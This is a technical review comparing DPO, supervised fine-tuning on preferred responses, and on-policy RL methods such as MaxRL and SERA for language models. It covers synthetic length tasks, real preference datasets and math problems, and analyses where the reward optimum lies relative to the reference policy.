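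In Skew Length, only on-policy DPO clearly differs from the rest of the four methods. The other three ended between 11.8 and 15.8, and their order means very little because the spreads are 9 to 14.

Offline DPO did worse in Skew Length than in Min Length, even though the skewed data lie closer to the peak. It converged in 0.12 hours instead of 1.3, but Tajwar and colleagues note that it levelled off at a worse solution. One possible reason is that the rejected responses in Skew Length are short too. If the shortened lengths follow an exponential distribution, preferred responses outnumber rejected ones only below the median length. Most of the responses that end above the median are rejected ones, so DPO trains the model not to stop there. A response that gets past the median might run on for a long time. If 95% of responses had one token and 5% had 203, the average would be about 11. On-policy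 DPO would avoid this, because the long responses would appear in its samples and be rejected.

### How much fresh samples mattered

As in the token bandit, Tajwar and colleagues varied how fresh the samples were by changing the batch size, here from 64 to 256 responses for PPO. Smaller batches gave shorter responses in Min Length, and the gaps in the reward model's score were larger in Skew Length. Batch size made hardly any difference in Mode Length, except that some runs with the freshest samples were unstable. RWR and REINFORCE showed similar patterns.

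Reusing samples did less harm than using old ones. In Min Length, taking two gradient steps on each sample instead of one helped best-of-N, and PPO did about as well with eight steps as with one. In Skew Length, however, eight steps made PPO unstable.

On-policy DPO also needed the least compute of the on-policy methods. In Min Length, it converged in 0.4 hours on a single GPU, compared with 4.84 hours for PPO and 15.5 for RWR.

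*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers another explanation, that fresh samples help when the reward is simpler to learn than the policy that maximises it, because a simple reward model then narrows the search for a policy. The experiments compare offline DPO with an online version that samples 25 responses per prompt and trains on the ones the reward model scores highest and lowest. Both versions use Pythia models and the same hyperparameters. On ordinary summaries of Reddit posts, the online version did clearly better. On two-word summaries, where the policy is about as simple as the reward, its advantage fell to about one percentage point.

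The advantage also disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about peaks, because the best response under ROUGE-L is the human's own wording, which a model will rarely produce. The peak is therefore misaligned, and fresh samples should have helped.

But the alternative explanation doesn't fit the length experiments perfectly either. In Min Length, the policy "stop at once" is as easy to learn as the reward "shorter is better", which would explain why offline and on-policy DPO reached the same final length. In Mode Length, the reward is just as simple, but the policy is harder to learn because it has to end the text at the right point. If the explanation were right, fresh samples should have helped in Mode Length, but they did not.

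### What the tie in Mode Length could mean

The tie may be partly because there was almost nothing to gain. The target, 203 tokens, is the average length in the dataset, and Tajwar and colleagues attribute the small effect of fresh samples to the reference policy being close to the optimal one. The reference policy's starting distance from the target was about zero if they measured it from the model's average length, or at most 84 tokens under the 256-token cap if they averaged the distances of individual responses. In Min Length, the starting distance was 203 tokens.

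The claim is partly about this kind of ceiling. But if a ceiling explains the tie, the tie doesn't show that likelihood training works well on aligned peaks, because an untrained model might have tied as well.

Unlike Mode Length, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* checks whether online and offline DPO tied because the ROUGE-L score had reached a ceiling. After online DPO failed to improve the score, an extra pass of offline DPO over the data improved it slightly, so a ceiling did not cause the tie.

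Another possibility is that none of the methods could learn the task. The response closer to 203 always wins, so DPO can keep lowering its loss by concentrating responses around that length. Pref-FT can only reproduce the spread of the preferred responses. If Pythia-1.4B could track the length of its responses, the average distance of individual responses from 203 should have been smaller for DPO than for Pref-FT. Perhaps the model couldn't track length well enough, or perhaps the measure didn't capture the difference.

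Larger models can learn to hit a length target. Schenke and Baumann (2025), in *Controlled Diversity*, added a required length to each prompt and trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses of exactly that length. The untrained model missed the target by 108% on average. Three epochs of supervised training reduced the error to 6.05%, and ten epochs to 5.35%. Starting from the three-epoch model, they then tried three further methods:

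| Further training | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.05% |
| PPO | 7.16% |
| DPO | 4.64% |
| ORPO, which combines a likelihood loss with a contrastive term | 3.12% |

PPO trained on only a quarter as many examples as DPO and ORPO, and DPO did worse than the supervised model on two of the four ways of measuring length. ORPO's contrastive term probably helped, since seven more epochs of supervised training achieved much less. But although the untrained model rarely hit the target, likelihood training alone had already removed about 94% of the original error, because every training response was exactly on the peak. The peak's position under the reference policy is therefore not enough to predict whether likelihood training will work.

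### Extrapolating past the data

Min Length has the opposite problem. Its optimum lies at the far end of a single direction, which favours any method that keeps going past the data. Suppose a model can only learn a score $s$ for each token it leaves out:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=-s\,|y|+\text{constant},$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response. The DPO loss on a pair is then

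$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta s\,(|y_l|-|y_w|)\big).$$

The rejected response is always longer, so a larger $s$ lowers the loss on every pair, and no value of $s$ is best. Responses get shorter for as long as training continues, and β affects only the speed. If the reference policy had the same small chance of stopping at every token and an average length of 203, a score of about 0.7 would bring the average down to 1. The loss doesn't depend on how rare short responses were initially.

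A similar experiment with bold section headings shows how far this can go. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with a controlled number of bold sections and then counted the sections it produced:

| Training | Average number of sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised, 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Supervised, 3 sections | 4.4 |
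| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 sections | 6.1 |

The model learned from pairs in which even the preferred response had fewer sections than the model already produced. After training, it turned nearly every word into a heading. This counts as success only because the reward has no upper limit. If the ideal number of sections had been nine, the same run would have failed badly. Supervised training on responses with nine sections also overshot, but by much less.

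The effect was much smaller when the two responses differed in general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. This raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas supervised training on its own responses lowered it to 62.7. So DPO's large advantage in Min Length is probably a poor guide to its gains on tasks where quality isn't one simple feature.

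DPO extrapolates along length even when length is not the reward. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used two datasets in which people's preferred responses were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones. After DPO, Pythia-2.8B wrote answers about twice as long on average, many of them well outside the range of lengths in the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that weaker models extrapolate along length much more than stronger ones, and that models of all sizes do so more when they stay close to the reference policy. A model as small as Pythia-1.4B is therefore likely to extrapolate strongly.

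In Min Length, extrapolation cannot do harm, because an empty response gets the highest possible reward. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) applies the same labelling rule to reasoning problems, always preferring the shorter of two sampled solutions, even when it is wrong. It measures accuracy as well as length, so a model that stopped answering would not appear successful.

### An experiment with the peak in the middle

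A better test would reward responses of a target length, such as 100 tokens, over both shorter and longer ones. One could fine-tune four copies of the same model so that 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% of their responses, respectively, have about 100 tokens, and then let each copy generate its own preference pairs. Only the reference policy would change, not the reward.

The remaining responses could come in two versions. In the first, they would all have about 190 tokens, so the shorter response would usually win, as in Min Length, but a method that kept shortening responses would eventually make them shorter than the target. In the second, half would have about 190 tokens and half about 10. Every copy would have an average length of about 100, and neither shortening nor lengthening all the responses would help. The three lengths differ enough that the model would not need to count tokens.

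Even the 50% copy would start an average of 45 tokens from the target, so it would have plenty of room to improve. With pairs sampled from the copy being trained, perfectly trained Pref-FT would raise a 50% share of 100-token responses to 75%, but would raise a 1% share only to about 2%. Each method's score would be the fraction of the starting distance it removed, and all methods would get the same number of tuning runs.

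If the position of the peak matters, DPO's lead over Pref-FT should grow as 100-token responses become rarer, even with no overall direction to follow. If DPO won Min Length mainly by extrapolating, its lead should mostly disappear in that version, however rare the target is. If the tie in Mode Length came from a ceiling, DPO should win even when half the responses are already on target.

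## Experiments on real preference data

Experimenters cannot choose where the reward peak lies in real preference data. Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with Pref-FT on two such datasets, and DPO performed better on both. Whether these results support the claim about misaligned peaks depends on where the peaks were. Tajwar and colleagues inferred the locations from a finding about response length and did not measure them.

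### DPO against Pref-FT

| | AlpacaFarm | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Pythia-1.4B | Mistral-7B, after supervised training on GPT-3.5 responses |
| Responses in each pair | Two from the reference policy | From other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Gold reward model | AlpacaFarm's model of human preferences | UltraRM, with 13 billion parameters |

A gold reward model is one whose scores the experimenters treat as the true reward. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, they also used it to choose the preferred response in each pair, so the labels are a model's imitation of human judgement.

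On both datasets, DPO improved the average gold reward over the reference policy by much more than Pref-FT did. Tajwar and colleagues plot these gains but don't list the numbers. On AlpacaFarm, they also varied the batch size for two on-policy methods, RWR and REINFORCE, and both did better with fresher samples, as in the length experiments.

The AlpacaFarm result would be likely wherever the peak was. Pref-FT can at best match the average reward of the responses it copies, here the better of each pair of reference samples. For any distribution of rewards, that average is at most 0.58 standard deviations above the average of a single sample. DPO doesn't have this limit, so it should beat Pref-FT if training goes reasonably well, unless the reference policy is already close to the maximum reward.

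UltraFeedback is a harder test for DPO because many of the preferred responses come from stronger models, which gives Pref-FT better responses to train on. DPO won both experiments, but they may fall in the same regime, and neither has a counterpart with an aligned peak. They therefore cannot show that DPO's advantage depends on where the peak is.

### The argument from length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that preference labels usually favour much longer responses. Tajwar and colleagues cite this finding to place both tasks in the misaligned regime. They conclude that the reward peaks away from the mode of human-written data, and therefore away from the mode of any reference policy.

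Singhal and colleagues studied three other datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, which ranks technical answers by votes; and RLCD, a set of synthetic conversations. They trained a reward model on each and used PPO to optimise a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
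| Correlation of length with the learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length of the longest of eight samples | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The labels favour longer responses only slightly, but the reward models favour them strongly. Singhal and colleagues identify the reward models as the main source of the length bias. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length was still 0.62 after they balanced the training pairs by length.

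This may help the argument, since the gold rewards on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback are also learned models and could have the same bias. But a bias towards length does not make the peak rare. On RLCD, the longest of eight samples from the starting model was on average longer than PPO's typical response, and on Stack it was nearly as long. WebGPT was the only dataset where PPO's responses were well beyond the lengths that eight samples usually reach. The KL penalty may have stopped PPO short of the peak, and Stack's responses were already close to the length limit, so the peaks could be further away than these lengths suggest. Still, length is clear evidence of a misaligned peak on only one of the three datasets.

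Length is also an incomplete measure of quality. PPO's reward gain on WebGPT came almost entirely from longer responses, but on Stack about half of the gain remained when Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length. Long responses with the right content could be much rarer under the reference policy than long responses in general. To find out, one would have to score samples from the reference policy with the gold reward model.

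### Opposite trends in the preferred response

On both datasets, DPO widened the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses, while under Pref-FT the gap stayed close to zero. The two datasets differ in what happened to each response:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Pythia on AlpacaFarm | less likely | less likely |
| DPO, Mistral on UltraFeedback | more likely | less likely |
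| Pref-FT, both datasets | more likely | more likely |

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to two of their conditions for making the preferred response more likely: enough model capacity and sufficiently different responses. UltraFeedback often pairs a GPT-4 response with one from GPT-3.5. But their token bandit test varied the number of prompts, not how different the responses were. The two language-model experiments also differ in model size, dataset and reference policy.

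There is a simpler explanation, based on who wrote the responses. For responses drawn from the reference policy, the average change in log-probability is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which is never positive. Every response in an AlpacaFarm pair is either the preferred or the rejected one, so on fresh pairs

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]=-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)\le 0.$$

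The preferred response's likelihood can rise on average only if the rejected response's likelihood falls by at least as much. The further the policy moves, the more likely both are to fall. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, so this limit does not apply. A policy that learns to write more like GPT-4 can make GPT-4's responses more likely.

As in the token bandit, training can succeed even when the log-probability of preferred responses falls. In the three-response example with β = 0.2, perfectly trained DPO makes C the most likely response, but the average log-probability of preferred responses falls by 0.83 because more than 98% of the winners in the data are A or B.

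In the AlpacaFarm results, Pref-FT made both preferred and dispreferred responses more likely. By the same identity, this could not happen on fresh pairs if the responses were exact samples from the reference policy. Tajwar and colleagues say that they tracked held-out data, so perhaps the responses came from a slightly different model or a different sampling temperature. Training Mistral-7B on pairs of its own responses would test the two explanations directly. If the preferred responses then became less likely, even in pairs with very different responses, the source of the data would be the better explanation.

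### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

In many preference pairs, the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, which is a small-scale version of a misaligned peak. If DPO is especially good at moving probability to rare responses, it should reverse many of these rankings.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO reverses few of the rankings that a model starts out getting wrong. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap between the two responses in pairs that the model already ranked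 correctly.

The DPO loss makes this possible because it rewards improvement over the reference. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred one. The policy has to make up all of $c$ before it ranks the pair correctly, which means that the loss on the pair must fall to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. With β = 0.1, a pair with $c=10$ has the right ranking only once its loss falls below 0.31, and a pair with $c=50$ only once its loss falls below 0.007.

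Gaps of this size are common. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 47 for the reference gap in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which corresponds to a factor of more than $10^{20}$ in probability. Differences in response length may explain much of this. If a model gives each token a probability of 37% on average, 47 extra tokens would produce such a gap, however good the longer response is. Chen and colleagues also found that several widely used chat models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Adjusting for length raised this to 53% to 54%.

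Some rankings should stay wrong even after perfect training, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference. Suppose people prefer the better response 80% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then shifts the log-ratio by 13.9 towards that response, which corrects a wrong ranking only if the gap is smaller than 13.9. If the gaps followed a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 47, this shift would correct about a quarter of the wrong rankings.

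Published estimates lie on both sides of this figure. Chen and colleagues calculate that a perfectly trained model would rank 93% to 99% of pairs correctly. But these figures are medians over a range of β, and they assume that a preference is almost certain whenever all the recorded raters agreed. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* finds that for 45.5% of pairs the reward difference is too small to outweigh the reference policy's preference for the rejected response. However, its average reward difference is only 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that people have almost no preference between the two responses.

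Correcting more rankings does not necessarily produce better responses either. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's output to another model's) rose together early in DPO training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. DPO can therefore improve a model's output without correcting many rankings, so its success on real data is weak evidence that it moves probability to the rare responses it trains on. As in the token bandit, the model may instead be learning which features the preferred responses share.

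### Hybrid-DPO

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO stops correcting wrongly ranked pairs too early. The weight on a pair can shrink while the policy still prefers the rejected response, which the paper calls premature satisfaction.

Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference. The weight on a pair is $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}))$. In their example, β is 1, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −3 and $\Delta_\theta$ has risen to −1. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

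Such a small gap would hardly matter at the β of 0.1 or 0.01 that they use in their own experiments, since even at 0.1 the weight would still be 0.45. But real pairs often have larger gaps, which make the problem serious. If $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −47 and $\Delta_\theta$ has reached −10, the weight at β = 0.1 is only 0.02.

Choosing a better reference model does not remove these pairs. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were still in the wrong order under a Llama-3-8B model already trained with SimPO, a contrastive method that has no reference model. Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, changes one term of the DPO loss:

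$$\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\}.$$

The loss changes only for pairs that the reference ranks wrongly, where it treats the two responses as if they had been equally likely at the start. In the small example, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. In these pairs, the preferred response is the rarer one, and the KL penalty no longer protects the more common response.

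In one run on UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly with Hybrid-DPO and 55.9% with DPO. The full method also uses the SimPO-trained model as its reference and requires an extra margin on every pair. An ablation separates the effects of these changes. The scores below average the raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B.

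| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 32.1% |
| SimPO | 36.5% |
| Hybrid-DPO, changed term only | 36.8% |
| Hybrid-DPO, full method | 41.0% |

The changed term accounts for a little over half of the gain over DPO. By itself it does about as well as SimPO, which drops the reference for every pair but also adjusts for length. Ordinary DPO therefore performs well below what is possible, partly because of pairs in which the preferred response is less likely under the reference. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method could amplify label errors, because the label is sometimes wrong when the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability.

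They do not compare any of these methods with supervised training on the preferred responses (Pref-FT), so DPO may underperform on wrongly ranked pairs and still beat Pref-FT. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* comes closer to testing the claim because it deliberately makes the reference worse. It first trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then runs DPO on clean pairs. The length-controlled win rates were 16.8%, 15.0% and 15.4%, so more damage did not always lower the score. This experiment also lacks a Pref-FT run, which would show whether DPO's lead grows as the reference gets worse, as the claim predicts.

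### When supervised training keeps up

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found that supervised training can match or beat a pipeline that includes DPO. The experiments used the same prompts for every method and several base models, including Llama, Mistral, Mixtral and Yi. The DPO pipeline used 10% of the prompts for supervised training and the rest for preference pairs. Each pair contained one response from a teacher model and one from the model in training, and GPT-4 or Claude judged which was better. The same judge scored the final models.

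When GPT-3.5 was the teacher and GPT-4 was the judge, adding DPO after supervised training on GPT-3.5's responses usually raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points. But for every base model, supervised training on GPT-4's responses did at least as well as this two-step method. The comparison is uneven because the two-step method learned mostly from GPT-4's judgments of weaker answers rather than from GPT-4's own answers.

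A second experiment is fairer because the judge also served as the teacher for the DPO pipeline, so both methods could learn from the judge's responses. DPO improved little, if at all, on supervised training alone.

Tajwar and colleagues count these results as support because the judge's favourite responses lie in likely regions of the data. But the claim concerns the peak's probability under the reference policy, not how common it is in the data. The second experiment fits the claim reasonably well, since the first stage of supervised training had already moved the reference policy towards GPT-4's style. The first fits less well, because both methods started from the same base models and likelihood training did better because its data were closer to the peak.

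Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 100-action bandit. A teacher mostly picks actions near the 80th percentile of reward, and a student picks actions near the 40th. The student rarely picks the best actions, so the peak is misaligned. Even so, supervised training on the teacher's actions, a likelihood-only method, achieves higher reward than the KL-penalised optimum for a reward learned from pairs of the student's actions.

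They also swapped preference data between models. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% when the non-teacher responses were its own and 68.5% when they came from Llama 7B. Llama 7B had a win rate of 45.0% with its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's. With standard errors of about 1.7 points, neither difference is clear. The model being trained mattered far more than the source of the responses, since Mistral's win rate was 23.5 points higher than Llama's with either set.

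The quality of the preferred responses relative to the model's own seems to explain more of these results than the position of the peak does. DPO did better than supervised training in the 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues, where the preferred responses were the model's own, and on AlpacaFarm, where they were only the better of two responses from the reference policy. Supervised training caught up when the responses came from a much stronger teacher. The UltraFeedback result is harder to explain this way, because Pref-FT did worse than DPO even though its training data included GPT-4 responses. This is possibly because many of the winning responses came from GPT-3.5 or similar models, whose style the reference policy had already learned.

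Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their result to human feedback. People asked to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, but they can still recognise a better answer. Human preference data may therefore contain few responses worth copying, which would favour DPO even when the reference policy often produces responses close to the peak.

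## Tasks with checkable answers where success is rare

Programs can check answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks and mazes, so experimenters can measure where the reward peak lies rather than infer it, as they must with preference data. If a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the peak for a prompt is the set of all correct responses. Its probability under the reference policy is the chance $p$ that the starting model succeeds, which varies by prompt. A prompt with $p=0.5$ has an aligned peak, and one with $p=0.01$ has a misaligned peak.

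A training set usually contains both problems the model sometimes solves and problems it fails on every sampled attempt. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts at more than half of the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used collection.

Researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A problem with $p=0.01$ has a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@k at large $k$ therefore shows whether training has kept rare solutions or lost them.

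### Weighting prompts by 1/p

For a checkable task the expected reward is $p$ itself, so ordinary reinforcement learning follows the gradient $\nabla p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) maximises $\log p$ instead:

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

This multiplies the gradient by 2 for a prompt with $p=0.5$ and by 100 for one with $p=0.01$, so the harder prompt's weight relative to the easier one is 50 times what it would be in ordinary reinforcement learning.

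Dividing by $p$ cancels the factor that slowed rare responses in the earlier one-step calculations. If a single logit controls success, ordinary reinforcement learning raises it at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for the easier prompt and 0.01 for the harder one. Maximizing $\log p$ instead raises it at the rate $1-p$, which is 0.5 for the easier prompt and 0.99 for the harder one.

The standard series for the logarithm connects this objective to pass@k:

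$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. At $p=0.5$ the first four terms supply 94% of the weight, but at $p=0.01$ reaching 95% takes about 300 terms.

Training does not require knowing $p$. Writing $\nabla p$ as a sum over correct responses and dividing by $p$ gives

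$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{y\text{ correct}}\frac{\pi(y)}{p}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big|\,y\text{ correct}\big].$$

The paper's method, MaxRL, draws $N$ responses and averages $\nabla\log\pi$ over only the correct ones. REINFORCE computes the same sum but divides by $N$. When no response is correct, MaxRL makes no update. This happens with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the expected update is $[1-(1-p)^N]\,\nabla\log p$, which is the series cut off after $N$ terms. More samples bring MaxRL's expected update closer to $\nabla\log p$, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

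| Weight on $\nabla p$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, with a large group of samples | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | 2 | 15 |
| MaxRL, 128 samples | 2 | 72 |
| Exact $\log p$ | 2 | 100 |

The practical version of MaxRL also subtracts the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over all the samples. If one response in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of +15 and each failure gets −1. The failures therefore contribute a negative gradient, but the subtracted term averages to zero over all possible groups and serves to reduce noise. Because MaxRL skips groups without a success, the term also changes the objective slightly, ending the series one term earlier.

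### What MaxRL gained

Image classification can be used to check the theory because the exact gradient of $\log p$ is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. With a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting success rate, even with many samples per image. MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training when it had enough samples.

The maze experiment used a transformer with about 3 million parameters and a million different 17-by-17 mazes. After 9,000 steps, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 epochs. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook them at around 30 and reached a higher peak.

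The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL achieved higher pass@k than both GRPO and the starting model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

Success was rare in these tasks, but it did occur. The maze model, for instance, first had a short stage of supervised training so that it would sometimes succeed.

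### Limited samples

With few samples, MaxRL gives hard prompts much less than their full weight. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, calculate that the practical estimator multiplies each prompt's $\nabla\log p$ by

$$\kappa(p,N)=1-(1-p)^{N-1}.$$

With 16 samples, $\kappa$ is almost 1 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.14 at $p=0.01$. Dividing by $\kappa$ would correct the average but amplify the noise, so SERA moves samples from easy prompts to hard ones until their $\kappa$ values are roughly equal. If these two prompts shared 32 samples, the ideal split would be about 1.4 for the easy prompt and 30.6 for the hard one, and each would get 26% of its gradient. In practice, SERA gives each prompt a whole number of samples within upper and lower limits, and estimates $p$ from earlier epochs.

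On ImageNet, where the classifier supplies $p$ exactly, the cosine similarity between the sampled gradient and the exact one rose from 0.43 with MaxRL to 0.63. Chen and colleagues also repeated the school-mathematics experiment, testing on a cleaned version of GSM8K:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.8% | 84.4% |
| GRPO | 30.5% | 50.6% |
| MaxRL | 32.6% | 72.2% |
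| SERA | 33.0% | 77.3% |
| PKPO, which optimises pass@k directly | 19.9% | 90.2% |

GRPO made the model much better on a single attempt, but the model could no longer solve many problems that it could previously solve within 256 attempts. MaxRL and SERA prevented much of that loss, but not all of it. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SERA's pass@512 on the 2025 AIME was 6.67 points higher than MaxRL's, a difference of two problems out of thirty.

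Putting even more weight on hard prompts increases the variance of the updates. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies weights of $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary reinforcement learning and $\gamma=1$ corresponds to maximizing $\log p$, and derives an unbiased estimator for a truncated version of each. With 16 samples and $\gamma=2$, a group with one success produces an update 8.5 times as large as it would in MaxRL. The variance of that update is 72 times as large, and all of it comes from a single response.

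Zheng also compares the weights for one small step of fixed length, treating the gradients of different prompts as independent. Ordinary reinforcement learning ($\gamma=0$) is then best for average pass@1, because it is steepest ascent on that objective. The $1/p$ weighting can do better on pass@1 only over many steps. This fits the GSM8K runs, where MaxRL started more slowly and ended higher. Zheng's results are mathematical, and no training runs show which $\gamma$ works best.

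### The other meaning of "likelihood"

MaxRL's success seems to contradict the claim about misaligned peaks. In the 2024 paper by Tajwar and colleagues, methods that only maximise likelihood did worst when good responses were rare, but in the 2026 MaxRL paper, which has the same first author, maximising likelihood helps most in that situation.

The two papers maximise different likelihoods. Pref-FT maximises the likelihood of a fixed set of selected responses, which it tries to imitate. MaxRL maximises the likelihood of succeeding, by any route, and estimates the gradient from the model's current samples. An identity in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes the difference exact. Let $q$ be a distribution of correct demonstrations, and let $\pi^+$ be the policy restricted to its own correct responses and rescaled to sum to one. Then

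$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^+)-\log p.$$

Imitation minimises the left-hand side, so it also penalises correct solutions that differ from the demonstrations. MaxRL minimises only $-\log p$. In preference training, the imitated responses may not be good, as in the three-response example.

The same paper shows that $-\log p$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\pi)$. This is a forward KL, so MaxRL counts as mode-covering, but it covers only the correct solutions that the policy already produces.

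MaxRL therefore belongs with on-policy reward-weighted regression, which reached the distant peak in the token bandit without a negative gradient. It supports the "or" version of the 2024 claim, in which fresh samples can be enough. Its lead over GRPO and RLOO is little evidence about the effect of negative gradients, since all three methods have them in practice. For a single prompt, $\nabla p$ and $\nabla\log p$ differ only in length, so MaxRL's advantage comes from how it weights prompts relative to each other. The token bandit could not test this because its best response was the same for every prompt.

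### Training on wrong answers alone

Training on the negative gradient alone tests its effect more directly. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct answers and another only on its incorrect ones. Both copies generated fresh answers to the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition-style dataset.

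| | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Pushing down wrong answers alone achieved nearly all of GRPO's improvement in single-attempt accuracy on MATH, and it preserved coverage better. Training on correct answers alone reduced coverage on both tests. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that the probability removed from wrong answers moves to alternatives that were already likely under the model, as in the squeezing effect.

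That explanation is incomplete because the two objectives have identical gradients. One raises the total probability of correct answers, $p$, and the other lowers the total probability of wrong answers, $1-p$, which is the same thing. With unlimited fresh samples and plain gradient steps, the two copies would follow the same path, so the difference must come from limited samples or from details such as clipping and reusing a batch for several updates.

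Sampling noise is a likely cause. On a problem that the model nearly always solves, positive-only training keeps reinforcing whichever solutions it happens to draw, and the policy can drift towards a few of them. Negative-only training makes almost no updates there. When the success rate is $p=0.01$, negative-only training updates on 99% of the samples, and most of the effect is noise. If noise is the cause, negative-only training should work best on aligned peaks, contrary to what the usual claim suggests. Consistent with this, the starting model already solved 63.2% of the MATH test problems on its first attempt.

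Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone. Adding correct answers back with a tenth of the usual weight prevented the decline and raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME to 56.7%. The experiments used only Qwen models, which start out strong at mathematics.

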